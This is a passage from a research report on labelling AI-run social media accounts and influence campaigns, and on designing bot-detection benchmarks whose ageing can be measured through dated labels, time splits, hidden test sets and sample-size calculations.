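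Katyal writes that no public dataset of confirmed AI-driven bots with manual labels exists. Fox8-23 comes close, and its bots would be a useful test even though its human sample is too old. Most of the fox8 bots were more than seven years old, while the humans in Katyal's dataset averaged 6.6 years and the bots 3.9. The combined detector relied on account age more than any other feature, so the age of the fox8 bots would push it towards classifying them as human, although their follower counts, 74 on average, would have the opposite effect.

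## Who can label AI-run accounts across platforms, and should the label go on an account or a campaign?

Labelling a real account as AI-run requires knowing that a language model wrote its posts and that no person was choosing them. Platforms, AI developers, governments and outside researchers each see part of the evidence.

### What each party can see

A platform records the internet address and device used for every login, and whether each post came through the app, a browser or the API. These records can tie hundreds of accounts to one operator even when their posts have nothing in common. But they don't show whether a person or an AI wrote the text, and an agent that works through an ordinary browser may look much like a person using one.

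An AI developer sees the prompts and the answers, and whether the requests came from a chat window or from another program. But many requests are ambiguous. In October 2025 OpenAI described a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. The developer's logs also don't show what happened to the answer. A person or a program may have posted it, or nobody may have used it.

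Operators also use more than one company's models. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that made videos for YouTube with other companies' AI tools. Open-weight models, like those behind the campaigns in the Times investigation, leave a larger gap, because their developers have no logs of what operators run on private hardware. A benchmark labelled by developers would therefore contain mostly operators who used commercial chatbots and miss many who ran open-weight models with the safeguards switched off.

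Governments can seize servers and compel companies to hand over records, so they probably have the best evidence available. But they usually publish it to support a prosecution or a policy, seldom as data for testing detectors. After the 2016 US election, the House Intelligence Committee released 3,517 Facebook ads bought by the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company that ran fake accounts. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ads were released as redacted PDF files. When the evidence stays secret, as in the dispute over IntelEye, outsiders have to decide whether to believe an anonymous official or a company's denial.

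| Who labels | What they see | What they miss | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Logins, devices, deleted posts | Which model, if any, wrote the text; activity elsewhere | Threat reports; formerly, whole archives of removed accounts |
| AI developers | Prompts, answers, patterns of use | Privately run models; what happens to the output | Case studies |
| Governments | Seized servers, company records, intelligence | Operations they don't investigate | Court documents, announcements |
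| Outside researchers | Public posts and profiles | Logins, prompts, the operator's identity | Datasets, often with uncertain labels |

Combining the first two kinds of record would give much stronger labels. If a developer's log contains a reply generated at 10:04 and the same words appear on a platform at 10:05, the account almost certainly posted a model's text. A long run of such matches, with a program sending requests at all hours, would be good evidence that no person was choosing the posts. Companies already cooperate on investigations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes one into a Cambodian scam network that began with a lead from WhatsApp. But the companies' cooperation served to disrupt the network, and such work gives the public a case study.

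### Takedown datasets

Twitter used to publish far more. For operations that it took down between 2018 and 2021, it released the removed accounts with their complete tweet histories. These archives contained no ordinary accounts, so nobody could measure false positives with them alone. Seckin and colleagues added ordinary accounts to 26 of the campaigns, which Twitter had attributed to 16 state actors. They chose the controls for each campaign as follows:

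1. List every hashtag that the campaign's accounts used, and the dates on which they used it.
2. Find other accounts that used the same hashtag on the same date.
3. Fetch up to 100 posts that each of these accounts published that day, whatever the subject.

If a campaign account used #election on 10 September 2019, anyone else who used it that day could become a control. This method yielded over 13 million posts from 303,000 control accounts. The campaign and control data come from the same period and share some topics, which is a clear improvement on cresci-2017 and fox8-23. Seckin and colleagues also released the posts themselves, with names and links replaced by codes. Later users therefore don't have to fetch anything from X, but they can't easily look up an account to recheck its label.

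The way the team collected the controls still makes them easy to spot, because the dataset has only a few days of each control's posts but each influence account's whole history, which can span years. In the Cuban campaign, the 503 influence accounts have 4.8 million posts, about 9,500 each, while the controls average 45, so a detector could get a high score there by counting posts. Seckin and colleagues warn about the mismatch and suggest comparing accounts that were active at the same times.

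Some of the controls may be mislabelled too. Controls chosen through a popular hashtag such as #crypto can include coordinated spammers unrelated to the state campaign. If a detector correctly flagged these spammers, they would count as false positives. Influence accounts that never used a hashtag may have no suitable controls.

The other half of the data contains only campaigns that Twitter caught, and no choice of controls can fix that. In June 2020 Twitter released 7,340 accounts that it attributed to Turkey's ruling party. *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) compares them with 7,973 suspected accounts found live on the platform. If most of these suspicions were right, the release left out a large part of the activity.

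The effect on a detector's score can be large. Suppose all campaigns are the same size, half copy their posts and half reword them, and a platform catches 80% of the copying campaigns and 20% of the rewording ones. A detector that recognises 90% of accounts in copying campaigns and 30% in rewording ones would have a recall of 78% on the takedown data, but 42% on the campaigns the platform missed.

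These 26 datasets are also too old to provide direct evidence about AI-run accounts, since the takedowns all came before ChatGPT. Extending them would be difficult. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) report in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* that X no longer offers the archive. Telegram publishes no takedown data, according to Antonakaki and Ioannidis. Reddit once named 944 accounts that it suspected of links to the IRA. Meta still issues threat reports, but a detector can't be tested on a description of a network.

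### Researcher access under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act may restore some of the lost access. Its Article 40 requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to share data with researchers who study "systemic risks" such as threats to elections. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles most applications because most of the large platforms have their EU base there. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* describes two routes. Under Article 40(12), researchers ask the platform directly for public data, such as posts. Under Article 40(4), researchers can get non-public data after a national regulator vets them and their project. They would need this second route to get login and device records.

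The first route exists but works unevenly. The European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X had failed to give researchers access to public data, according to the law firm Matheson. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that X had delayed reviews, set tight quotas and blocked scraping (the automated copying of public pages). The decision also confirmed that platforms may not use prices to restrict research, which matters for bot datasets given what X now charges to read a million accounts. X had until mid-April 2026 to submit a plan. In October 2025 the Commission said it had issued preliminary findings about researchers' access to four platforms, including TikTok and Meta's.

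The second route opened on 29 October 2025 (European Commission, *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms*, 2025). By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). An official said at the time that regulators were getting closer to granting access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Four months later, they still had not approved any applications, according to a report on a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

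Applying is difficult partly because researchers must ask for specific data without knowing what the platform collects, as the Weizenbaum Institute points out. Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data, but the European Commission's rules don't require these to be exhaustive, and Weller found them superficial so far. Applicants must also show that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure, and need everything they ask for. Bruns adds that a study of several platforms needs a separate application for each. A team that wanted login records from X, TikTok and Instagram would therefore need three successful applications, under a procedure that nobody had yet completed. Even then, the confidentiality conditions might let the team publish the labels but not the records behind them.

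The law doesn't cover every platform that matters here. It covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, and the Commission added Reddit in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. Telegram and Bluesky do not seem to be covered, but both let outsiders collect public posts in bulk anyway.

ChatGPT joined the list as a search engine, at the same time as Reddit, so researchers could in principle request an AI developer's internal data too. It is unclear whether the designation covers only ChatGPT's search functions or also the kind of logs that would show someone running fake accounts. Either way, it would not help with open-weight models.

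### From one platform to another

Even with perfect access, a detector built for Twitter could not simply move to another platform, because many of its inputs don't exist there.

| | X | Telegram channels | TikTok | Reddit | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main content | Short posts | Messages broadcast to subscribers | Videos | Posts and comments in forums | Short posts |
| Public lists of followers | Yes | No, only a count | Yes, unless the user hides them | No | Yes |
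| Ways of resharing | Reposts, quotes | Forwards | Reposts, duets, stitches | Crossposts | Reposts, quotes |
| Article 40 applies | Yes | Apparently not | Yes | Since August 2026 | Apparently not |

Bluesky is the most like the old Twitter, and a follower ratio could be calculated there in the same way. The ratio has no equivalent on Telegram, where a channel has subscribers but follows nobody. Telegram does provide a precise record of forwarding. For each forwarded message, Antonakaki and Ioannidis could store the channel it came from, the original message and the original time, and so reconstruct its path from channel to channel. But the label would go on a channel, and the public can't see who runs it. On TikTok, much of the evidence is in sound and pictures. Pote and colleagues cite research that found influence accounts there using AI-generated voice-overs and split-screen videos, which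 a detector trained on tweets could not process.

The inputs that survive nearly everywhere are text, posting times and shared links. An agent can vary all three.

Nobody appears to have trained a detector on one real platform, tested it on another and published how much worse it did. In the closest experiment, by La Gatta and colleagues, detectors trained on Twitter data did about as well as guessing on DartPost. But DartPost was a small research platform with different bots, so the result is weak evidence of how well a detector would transfer between, say, X and Bluesky. A cleaner test would use accounts that one operator ran on both platforms in the same months, with ordinary users from each as controls. The agents in the Times investigation opened accounts on four platforms, so suitable data exists, but only the companies and perhaps some governments have it.

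Collection methods also skew the data differently on each platform. Antonakaki and Ioannidis started with six Telegram channels and followed forwarding links outward, much as the TwiBot teams had followed links between users. Only three of the six forwarded other channels' messages, and all three were pro-Russian or devoted to alternative geopolitics, so the crawl collected too many such channels. They then searched for other perspectives and added 28 channels, which supplied half of all the messages about the conflict. Israeli channels still accounted for only 5%, and a further search found no more that qualified, because the large ones publish in Hebrew and the dataset covers English and Russian. A detector trained on the first crawl could easily have treated a political outlook as a sign of manipulation.

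### Labelling campaigns instead of accounts

These difficulties are one reason to label the campaign, meaning a group of accounts that act for the same operator, rather than the individual account. An AI-run account may look unremarkable until someone compares it with others in its campaign, as the fox8 bots did. Most of the evidence that platforms hold, such as shared devices, is also about groups. The links and accounts a campaign promotes can connect its activity across platforms, even where the profile fields don't match. Pote and colleagues cite a study that connected activity on X and YouTube this way before the 2024 US election.

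Their own paper, from October 2026, tests a method of finding such groups on the 26 datasets. The method needs no training and uses six indicators for each account: hashtags, links, the users it retweets, the posts it retweets, the half-hour periods in which it posts, and the apps it posts from.

1. For each indicator, list which accounts used which items. Give rare items more weight, because two accounts that share an obscure hashtag are more suspicious than two that share a popular one.
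2. Calculate how similar every pair of accounts is on that indicator.
3. Shuffle the links between accounts and items 1,000 times, keeping the number of items per account and the number of accounts per item the same. This shows how similar each pair would be by chance.
4. Link two accounts only if chance alone would rarely make them so similar (a 5% threshold, corrected for the large number of pairs).
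5. For each pair, count the indicators on which the two are linked.
6. Give each account the highest count it has with any other account.

Suppose accounts A and B share rare hashtags, retweet the same little-known users and post from the same unusual app, while A and C share only an app. A is linked to B on three indicators and to C on one, so A scores 3. The scores rank accounts by suspicion, and the links show which accounts might belong together.

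The results were modest, with a median AUC over the 26 campaigns of 0.64 using all six indicators and 0.56 without the apps. In ten of the campaigns, the influence accounts did not score significantly higher than the controls. X no longer supplies the name of the app behind each post, so anyone using the method there today would have to use the weaker version.

The controls may have distorted these figures in either direction. Each control account had posted the same hashtag as the campaign on the same day, so the controls resemble the campaign, and one another, more than ordinary users would. But a control with a few dozen posts has fewer chances to match another account than an influence account with thousands does. The rarity of influence accounts also makes false positives a problem. After the team's filtering, one of the Russian campaigns had 20 influence accounts and 25,550 controls,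 so even a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 256 false alarms.

One objection to campaign labels is that legitimate groups coordinate too, as when fan clubs, unions and party volunteers post the same links at the same time. Among the Telegram channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected, about one forward in ten came within roughly two minutes of the original message, and nobody has shown that these channels were secretly working together. A detector can find coordination, but it takes other evidence to show that the accounts are hiding who runs them.

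Shared tools can also make separate operations look connected. Pote and colleagues found Turkish and Russian clusters that were linked only because some accounts in each used Hootsuite, a commercial program for scheduling posts. They also found 48 apps called "erased" followed by a number, spread over about a dozen campaigns. They think different operators probably rented the same service, but could not confirm this, and Twitter may have given such names to deleted apps. If the operators did share a rental service, a method that groups accounts by app would merge their separate operations.

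Some people take part in coordinated activity without knowing it. The archives contain 33 apps from a family of web games called RoundYearFun, whose players had complained that the games posted and followed accounts on their behalf. Pote and colleagues opened a test account and authorised one of the apps, which followed three cryptocurrency accounts and liked four posts without any notification. A player's account is human, but some of its activity is part of someone else's promotion scheme, so a single bot-or-human label can't describe it fully.

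The more serious objection for the future is that agents can coordinate without posting anything identical. Nearly all of the six indicators depend on exact matches, but an agent with a goal can choose its own words, links and hours. In the Telegram experiment, rewording and staggering the posts reduced the corresponding detectors to about chance, while comparing meanings still worked for campaigns that posted often, even across languages. But people who share an opinion also write posts with similar meanings, so loosening the definition of coordination to catch agents will also catch more people who merely agree. The false alarms among alternative geopolitics channels suggest this is already happening.

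There are also few labelled campaigns. The 26 datasets contain thousands of influence accounts, but about half of those left after Pote and colleagues' filtering come from two campaigns, one from Russia and one from the United Arab Emirates. A score pooled across all the accounts would mostly reflect those two. Twitter's documentation suggests that some of the 26 datasets come from the same operation, including three of the Iranian ones, and merging them would leave 21. Anyone who runs a held-out test should merge them first, because a detector tested on one Iranian dataset may otherwise have trained on the rest of the same operation.

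A campaign label doesn't show who or what runs the accounts, either. People ran many influence accounts long before language models could, and an AI-run account that acts alone belongs to no campaign. It is better to record the campaign and the operator separately, noting which group an account belonged to, between which dates, and what evidence there is that a model was choosing its posts. The dates matter because Twitter's archives include everything an account ever posted. If an operation hijacked somebody's account in 2018, the archive gives that person's tweets from 2012 the same label as the propaganda.

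## How can a benchmark be built so that its ageing is measured?

To measure ageing, a benchmark's organisers have to test detectors repeatedly on accounts from different dates and keep everything else as constant as they can. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, points out that a single snapshot can't show drift, however researchers split it. The design below therefore works in rounds, and in each round the organisers collect and label new accounts by the same method.

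| Step | Fault it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the content that the labellers see | Record loss | Storage, and permission to keep deleted posts |
| 2. Date every label and re-check a sample | Label decay | A few hundred extra reviews a year |
| 3. Match humans and AI-run accounts by period and source | Collection artefacts | New human accounts in every round |
| 4. Try one-question rules before release | Remaining collection artefacts | Little computing, but some useful data may have to go |
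| 5. Split by time and by campaign | Inflated scores that hide behaviour drift | Smaller groups, so wider margins of error |
| 6. Keep a hidden test set and renew it | Detectors that have trained on the test | Fresh labelling, and less scrutiny by outsiders |
| 7. Retire parts on a stated rule | Obsolete accounts in the main score | Breaks in the series of scores |

### Collecting and labelling a round

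The saved record of each account should include the profile, posts, images, replies and follower links, each with its date. Researchers then don't have to fetch the account again and risk attaching an old label to a new owner's posts.

Each label needs the date of the judgement, the period of activity it covers and the evidence for it. If the organisers re-check a sample of 200 accounts after a year and find that 10 labels no longer fit the live accounts, about 5% of the labels have gone out of date, or between 3% and 9% allowing for sampling error. The saved records keep their labels unless new evidence, such as a takedown, shows that the original judgement was wrong.

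Recent labels are the most likely to need correcting. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), a study of programs that detect malicious Android apps, used no apps from after 2016, partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to stabilise. A bot benchmark could publish provisional scores and revise them a year later.

Labellers also need a way to record that they can't decide. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) describes a deepfake benchmark from Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human rights group WITNESS. Its real-world examples include a category for files on which experts couldn't reach a conclusion. Leaving such cases out would make the test easier than real use.

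A mismatch between the dates of the two halves can raise or lower scores. When Pendlebury and colleagues took harmless and malicious apps from different periods, one classifier had an F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.58 when the dates matched. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the study in *TESSERACT* with more apps and later years, and got 0.30 with mismatched dates and 0.47 with matching ones.

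Matching can also go too far. If AI-run accounts really are younger than human ones, choosing human accounts of the same age would remove a useful clue. It is safer to match only how and when the accounts were collected.

The one-question rules are the small decision trees that Hays and colleagues used, applied here before release. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, removed one giveaway of this kind in advance when they compared human-written abstracts with versions rewritten by language models. Publishing and indexing had reduced the human abstracts to plain punctuation, while the rewrites still had curved quotation marks and long dashes. A detector could have told them apart by punctuation alone, so the team converted all the abstracts to plain punctuation, which changed 46% of the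 rewrites and 17% of the human abstracts.

A simple rule that works across campaigns, periods and collection methods may reflect how AI-run accounts really behave, rather than an artefact of the dataset. The organisers should publish the score of the best simple rule that remains, so others can see how much a more complicated detector adds.

### Splitting by time and by campaign

Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test of a malware classifier:

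1. Every training example is older than every test example.
2. Within each test period, the harmless and malicious examples come from the same dates.
3. The share of malicious examples in the test is close to the real share, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

They trained classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on each month of 2015 and 2016. Two well-known classifiers had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83 in ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the years. Under the three conditions, their scores over the two test years were 0.58 and 0.32.

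Those last two figures are areas under time, a measure that condenses a series of scores into one number. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ from *n* equally spaced test periods, it is the average of successive pairs, averaged again:

area under time = [(*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 + (*s*₂ + *s*₃)/2 + … + (*s*ₙ₋₁ + *s*ₙ)/2] / (*n* − 1).

Suppose a bot detector has F1 scores of 0.90, 0.84, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.60 in five successive quarters. Averaging each pair of consecutive quarters gives 0.87, 0.795, 0.69 and 0.615, and the mean of those four averages is about 0.74. A single test in the first quarter would have given 0.90.

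The same scores in reverse order would also give 0.74, so the measure can't show whether a detector is getting better or worse. Kan and colleagues therefore also calculated it over shorter windows. They trained two classifiers, Drebin and DeepDrebin, on 2014 data and followed their scores for four years. Drebin is a conventional classifier, and DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same features.

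| Test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation (F1) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Months 1–12 (area under time) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Months 13–24 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Months 25–36 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Months 37–48 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All 48 months | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The earlier study had found the neural network more robust, but that advantage disappeared over the longer period. The decline was also uneven. Measured in three-month windows, Drebin's score fell to 0.31 early in the third year, recovered to 0.55 late in the fourth, and dropped to 0.14 in the final three months.

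The third condition is hard to apply to bots because nobody knows what share of accounts they really make up. F1 depends on that share, so a bot benchmark would do better to calculate area under time separately for recall and for the false positive rate, neither of which depends on it.

Even when the data is split by date, a campaign in the training data may still be running in the test period, so the organisers should report recall separately for continuing and new campaigns. If the test accounts are a random sample, the share that belong to new campaigns gives a rough upper limit for the share of bots of new kinds, which is the unmeasured quantity in the earlier formula for recall. It is only an upper limit because a new campaign may reuse a familiar kind of bot.

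A falling score still doesn't show whether new accounts are harder to detect or merely unfamiliar. The organisers can test this by running an unchanged detector and a retrained one on the same accounts. Nakajima and Mizuno did this with rewrites from 23 versions of language models, released between June 2023 and August 2026. They set each detector to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. For 18 of the 20 later versions, detectors trained only on the same company's earlier models caught at least 85% of the rewrites. But they caught only 27% of the rewrites from GPT-5 and 4% of those from Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer caught 97%, so its text was unfamiliar rather than hard to detect.

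They also ran the test in reverse, which the studies of Twitter bots had not done. Detectors trained on three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. The older model was just as hard to catch for a detector not trained on its output, so later models had not simply become better at imitating people.

These results suggest scheduling extra rounds around major model releases, in addition to the regular ones. Nakajima and Mizuno found that detectors transferred worse between models whose word frequencies differed more (a rank correlation of −0.85). Organisers could use that difference as an early warning, though they would often not know which model wrote a real influence account's posts.

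Apparent trends can also come from a detector's training data. On *LLMTrace* (2025), a collection of AI-written text, one detector's F1 rose by about 0.11 with each later year of model release, probably because the detector's training data had few examples from the small, older models.

### Hidden tests and retirement

Once a test set is public, developers can train on it. Roca and colleagues tried to discourage this by including only 250 images or 10 videos from each generator, which also makes it easier to add new generators. But they can't prevent it, so they advise buyers not to judge commercial detectors by the benchmark.

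A hidden test set offers stronger protection. Developers submit their detectors, and the organisers run them. The organisers can't do this with a commercial detector that runs only on its owner's servers, because testing it means sending the accounts to the company. They should treat those accounts as exposed and replace them in the next round.

Researchers also need to record which version of a detector they tested. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram, a commercial detector, missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 80% of Muse-Glimmer's. Soon after their test, at the end of September 2026, Pangram's maker retired the version they had used.

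Even if a test set is hidden, its scores can reveal its labels. If the set contains 385 AI-run accounts, changing a detector's answer for one of them moves recall by about a quarter of a percentage point. Somebody who submitted hundreds of slightly different detectors could work out individual labels. Rounding the scores and limiting submissions would make this much harder.

Age alone is a poor reason to remove accounts from a benchmark, though some do eventually stop being useful. In 41 of 104 pairs of models from the same company, Nakajima and Mizuno's detector for the later model caught fewer than half of the earlier model's rewrites. If operators still use the older model, removing it from the test would hide this weakness.

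A better rule might remove a campaign from the main score once it has been inactive for two years and no current campaign uses similar methods. Its accounts would move to an archive with a separate score. Announcing the rule in advance stops organisers from dropping campaigns that a favoured detector gets wrong.

Retirement changes the test, so the old and new versions need to overlap for one round. Suppose a detector scores 0.80 on the old version and 0.72 on the new one in the same month. The eight-point gap comes from the change of test and should not be counted as ageing.

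### What a round costs

The number of AI-run accounts needed to estimate recall *r* within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, is

1.96² × *r*(1 − *r*) / 0.05².

This is largest when recall is 0.5, which gives 385 accounts. If 2% of all accounts are AI-run, the organisers have to review about 19,250 randomly chosen accounts to find that many. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, a round would take about 240 working days. On X, fetching 200 posts from each account would also cost roughly $19,000 at the August 2026 price.

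Even this may not be enough to measure ageing. If recall in each of two rounds is uncertain by five points, the difference between them is uncertain by about seven. Halving the sample to save money would widen that to ten.

The calculation also treats accounts as independent, which they aren't if they belong to the same campaign. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of accounts per campaign and ρ measures how similar a detector's results are within a campaign. If the 385 accounts come from ten campaigns and ρ is 0.3, they give only as much information as about 31 independent accounts, and the margin of error grows from 5 points to about 17. Adding accounts from new campaigns reduces the margin of error more than adding accounts from the same ones.

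Stratified sampling reduces the number of reviews by looking harder where AI-run accounts are likely to be. Take a platform with a million accounts, 20,000 of them AI-run. Suppose that signals such as shared links, coordinated posting and several detectors' scores pick out 100,000 suspicious accounts, and that 18,000 of these are AI-run. Reviewing about 2,140 of the suspicious accounts would yield 385 AI-run ones. Reviewing 4,000 of the other 900,000 would yield about nine. The organisers then weight each group's recall by its estimated share of all AI-run accounts:

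overall recall = 0.9 × recall in the suspicious group + 0.1 × recall in the rest.

This takes 6,140 reviews instead of 19,250, with a margin of error of about six points in this example.

Labelling mistakes matter most in the group that looks innocent, because each AI-run account found there represents 225 others. If the labellers wrongly marked ten of the 4,000 accounts as AI-run, the estimated number in that group would more than double. Skipping the group would save most of the work, but it would make the benchmark circular in the same way as TwiBot-22, since accounts that existing methods miss would never enter the test.

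Retraining needs much less labelling, as the relearning experiment with Twitter botnets suggested. Each month, Pendlebury and colleagues retrained a classifier on the correct labels for the 1% of new apps it had classified with the least certainty. Using 709 labels over two years raised its area under time from 0.58 to 0.71, while labelling all 71,988 apps raised it only to 0.82. But these uncertain cases are not a representative sample of apps, so their labels can't replace a random test set.

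This method also relies on the classifier's confidence, which may itself become unreliable. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes testing whether the confidence stays reliable and the results stay stable over time.

### Has renewal worked elsewhere?

No bot benchmark appears to have been renewed regularly. TwiBot-22 followed TwiBot-20, but its accounts were collected and labelled differently, so a change in a detector's score between the two doesn't measure ageing. Research on AI-generated text and images offers better examples, though most are new datasets rather than renewed ones.

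*AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) orders 36 image generators by release date and divides them into nine groups. A detector trains on the first group and is scored on the second, then trains on both and is scored on the third, and so on. The best detector had an average AUC of 0.94 on the next group, compared with 0.99 on those it had trained on. Scores fell most sharply when the Stable Diffusion generators appeared.

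The design works, but the promised updates have been slow. In January 2026, the newest generators listed on Pellegrini and colleagues' website dated from August 2024, and the only results on its leaderboard were for the team's own three baselines.

The MNW benchmark has been updated at least once since its launch in July 2025. The project's website, *Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS Benchmark for AI and Deepfake Detection*, reports an update in spring 2026, but the site gives no detector scores from before and after that update, so it can't show how detectors aged.

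*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of ageing. The researchers used X's Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts, to collect 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and the same number of real images with misleading captions, matched by year. Between early 2023 and late 2025, recall fell from 75% to 39% for a detector called RINE, and from 82% to 62% for Gemma 3, a general-purpose model that can interpret images. False positive rates stayed fairly stable, so the AI-generated images had become harder for these detectors to classify, while the real ones had not.

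One weakness of the dataset is that its labels come from keywords and from Gemma 3 itself, although they matched manual labels for more than 90% of the images checked. The dataset also lacks deleted posts and AI-generated images that no user noticed, and those images may be the hardest to detect. The team designed the process to run again on later Community Notes, so a second round could show whether the decline has continued.

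Newer detectors may age more slowly. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested a detector called FOX on 33 image generators, 14 of them released after December 2024. Its average AUC was 0.93 on those 14 and, judging from the published averages, about 0.98 on the other 19. For a retrained version of RINE, another detector, the average AUC was only about 0.03 lower on the newer generators.

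Miyachi and Uys (2026) report in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* that frequent retraining raised the AUC of their company's detector from 0.84 to 0.90 on images from generators that the earliest version had never seen. They were testing their own product, though, and a better detector does not show that a benchmark is well maintained.

EvoBench, a benchmark for detecting AI-written text, tests detectors on successive versions of the same language model. *WaveDetect* (2026) reports that one detector's AUC differed by as much as 0.55 between versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, while another's differed by only 0.03. Measuring such differences requires recording each model's version as well as its name.

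Other teams date the dataset and don't update it. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected deepfakes that circulated in 2024 and found that the AUC of open-source detectors was 45% to 50% lower than on earlier benchmarks. Age explains only part of such a gap. The first study to use the dataset also retrained three open-source detectors on it, which reached accuracies of 61% to 69%. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, got 81% from one of the same methods by choosing better settings, close to the best commercial detector's 82%.

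Researchers usually respond to an outdated benchmark by building another. *AIGI-26* (2026), a new set of AI-generated images, came out in November and lists two others from the same year. New datasets cover current generators, but if each team chooses different images, their scores can't be compared over time. *LAMDA* (2025), a dataset for malware research, is a better model. It contains more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. Researchers could assemble it afterwards because old apps survive in archives. Old social media accounts often don't, so researchers building a bot benchmark have to save them as they go.

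### Objections

The most fundamental objection is that nobody can deliberately sample a campaign that nobody has found, so no set of known bots is comprehensive. Random sampling helps a little, because it can include an account before anyone suspects its campaign, but labellers still have to recognise the account. The organisers can test the labellers by adding planted accounts to the review. If the labellers recognise 30 of 50, they probably miss many accounts from real campaigns too.

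Comparing two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many accounts remain hidden. Suppose a platform uses login records to find 200 AI-run accounts, outside researchers find 150, and 100 appear on both lists. The researchers found half of the 200 accounts on the platform's list, so if they also found half of all the others, there are 150 / 0.5 = 300 in total. The two lists contain 250 different accounts, which leaves about 50 undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because accounts that evade one search often evade the other. The benchmark's recall therefore applies only to campaigns that somebody could find, and the organisers should say so.

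Others worry that publishing a benchmark teaches operators how to avoid detection. An operator could run new accounts through public detectors and change whatever gets them flagged, much as the bots on DartPost trained against one detector before the experiment. But keeping a benchmark secret makes it harder for outsiders to find its flaws. They discovered the "earthquake" rule only because they could examine cresci-2017. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and overall scores at once, let a few independent auditors inspect the hidden accounts, and release each round after retiring it. Operators would still learn something, but mostly about campaigns that had ended.

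Privacy is the hardest objection to answer, because the design depends on keeping posts that people may want to delete. Roca and colleagues avoided part of the problem by cloning the voices of dead people, whom research ethics rules don't protect. A bot benchmark can't do this because it needs real human accounts for comparison, and even AI-run accounts may use stolen photos, be hijacked from real users or contain conversations with real people. Replacing names with codes helps, but searching for the exact words of a public post can still reveal the account.

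Keeping only numerical features would protect people better, but labellers couldn't re-check the evidence, and future detectors couldn't use the text. It is better to keep the full records on a secure server and run the detectors there. Even then, the organisers need a legal basis for keeping the data, and the platform's terms may require them to remove deleted posts.

When the benchmark's maintainers have to delete an account, they should record its label, its round and the date of removal, but nothing that identifies the owner. They should then recalculate every detector's earlier scores on the accounts that remain. Otherwise, deletions could shift recall as Twitter's suspensions do, and the shift would look like ageing.
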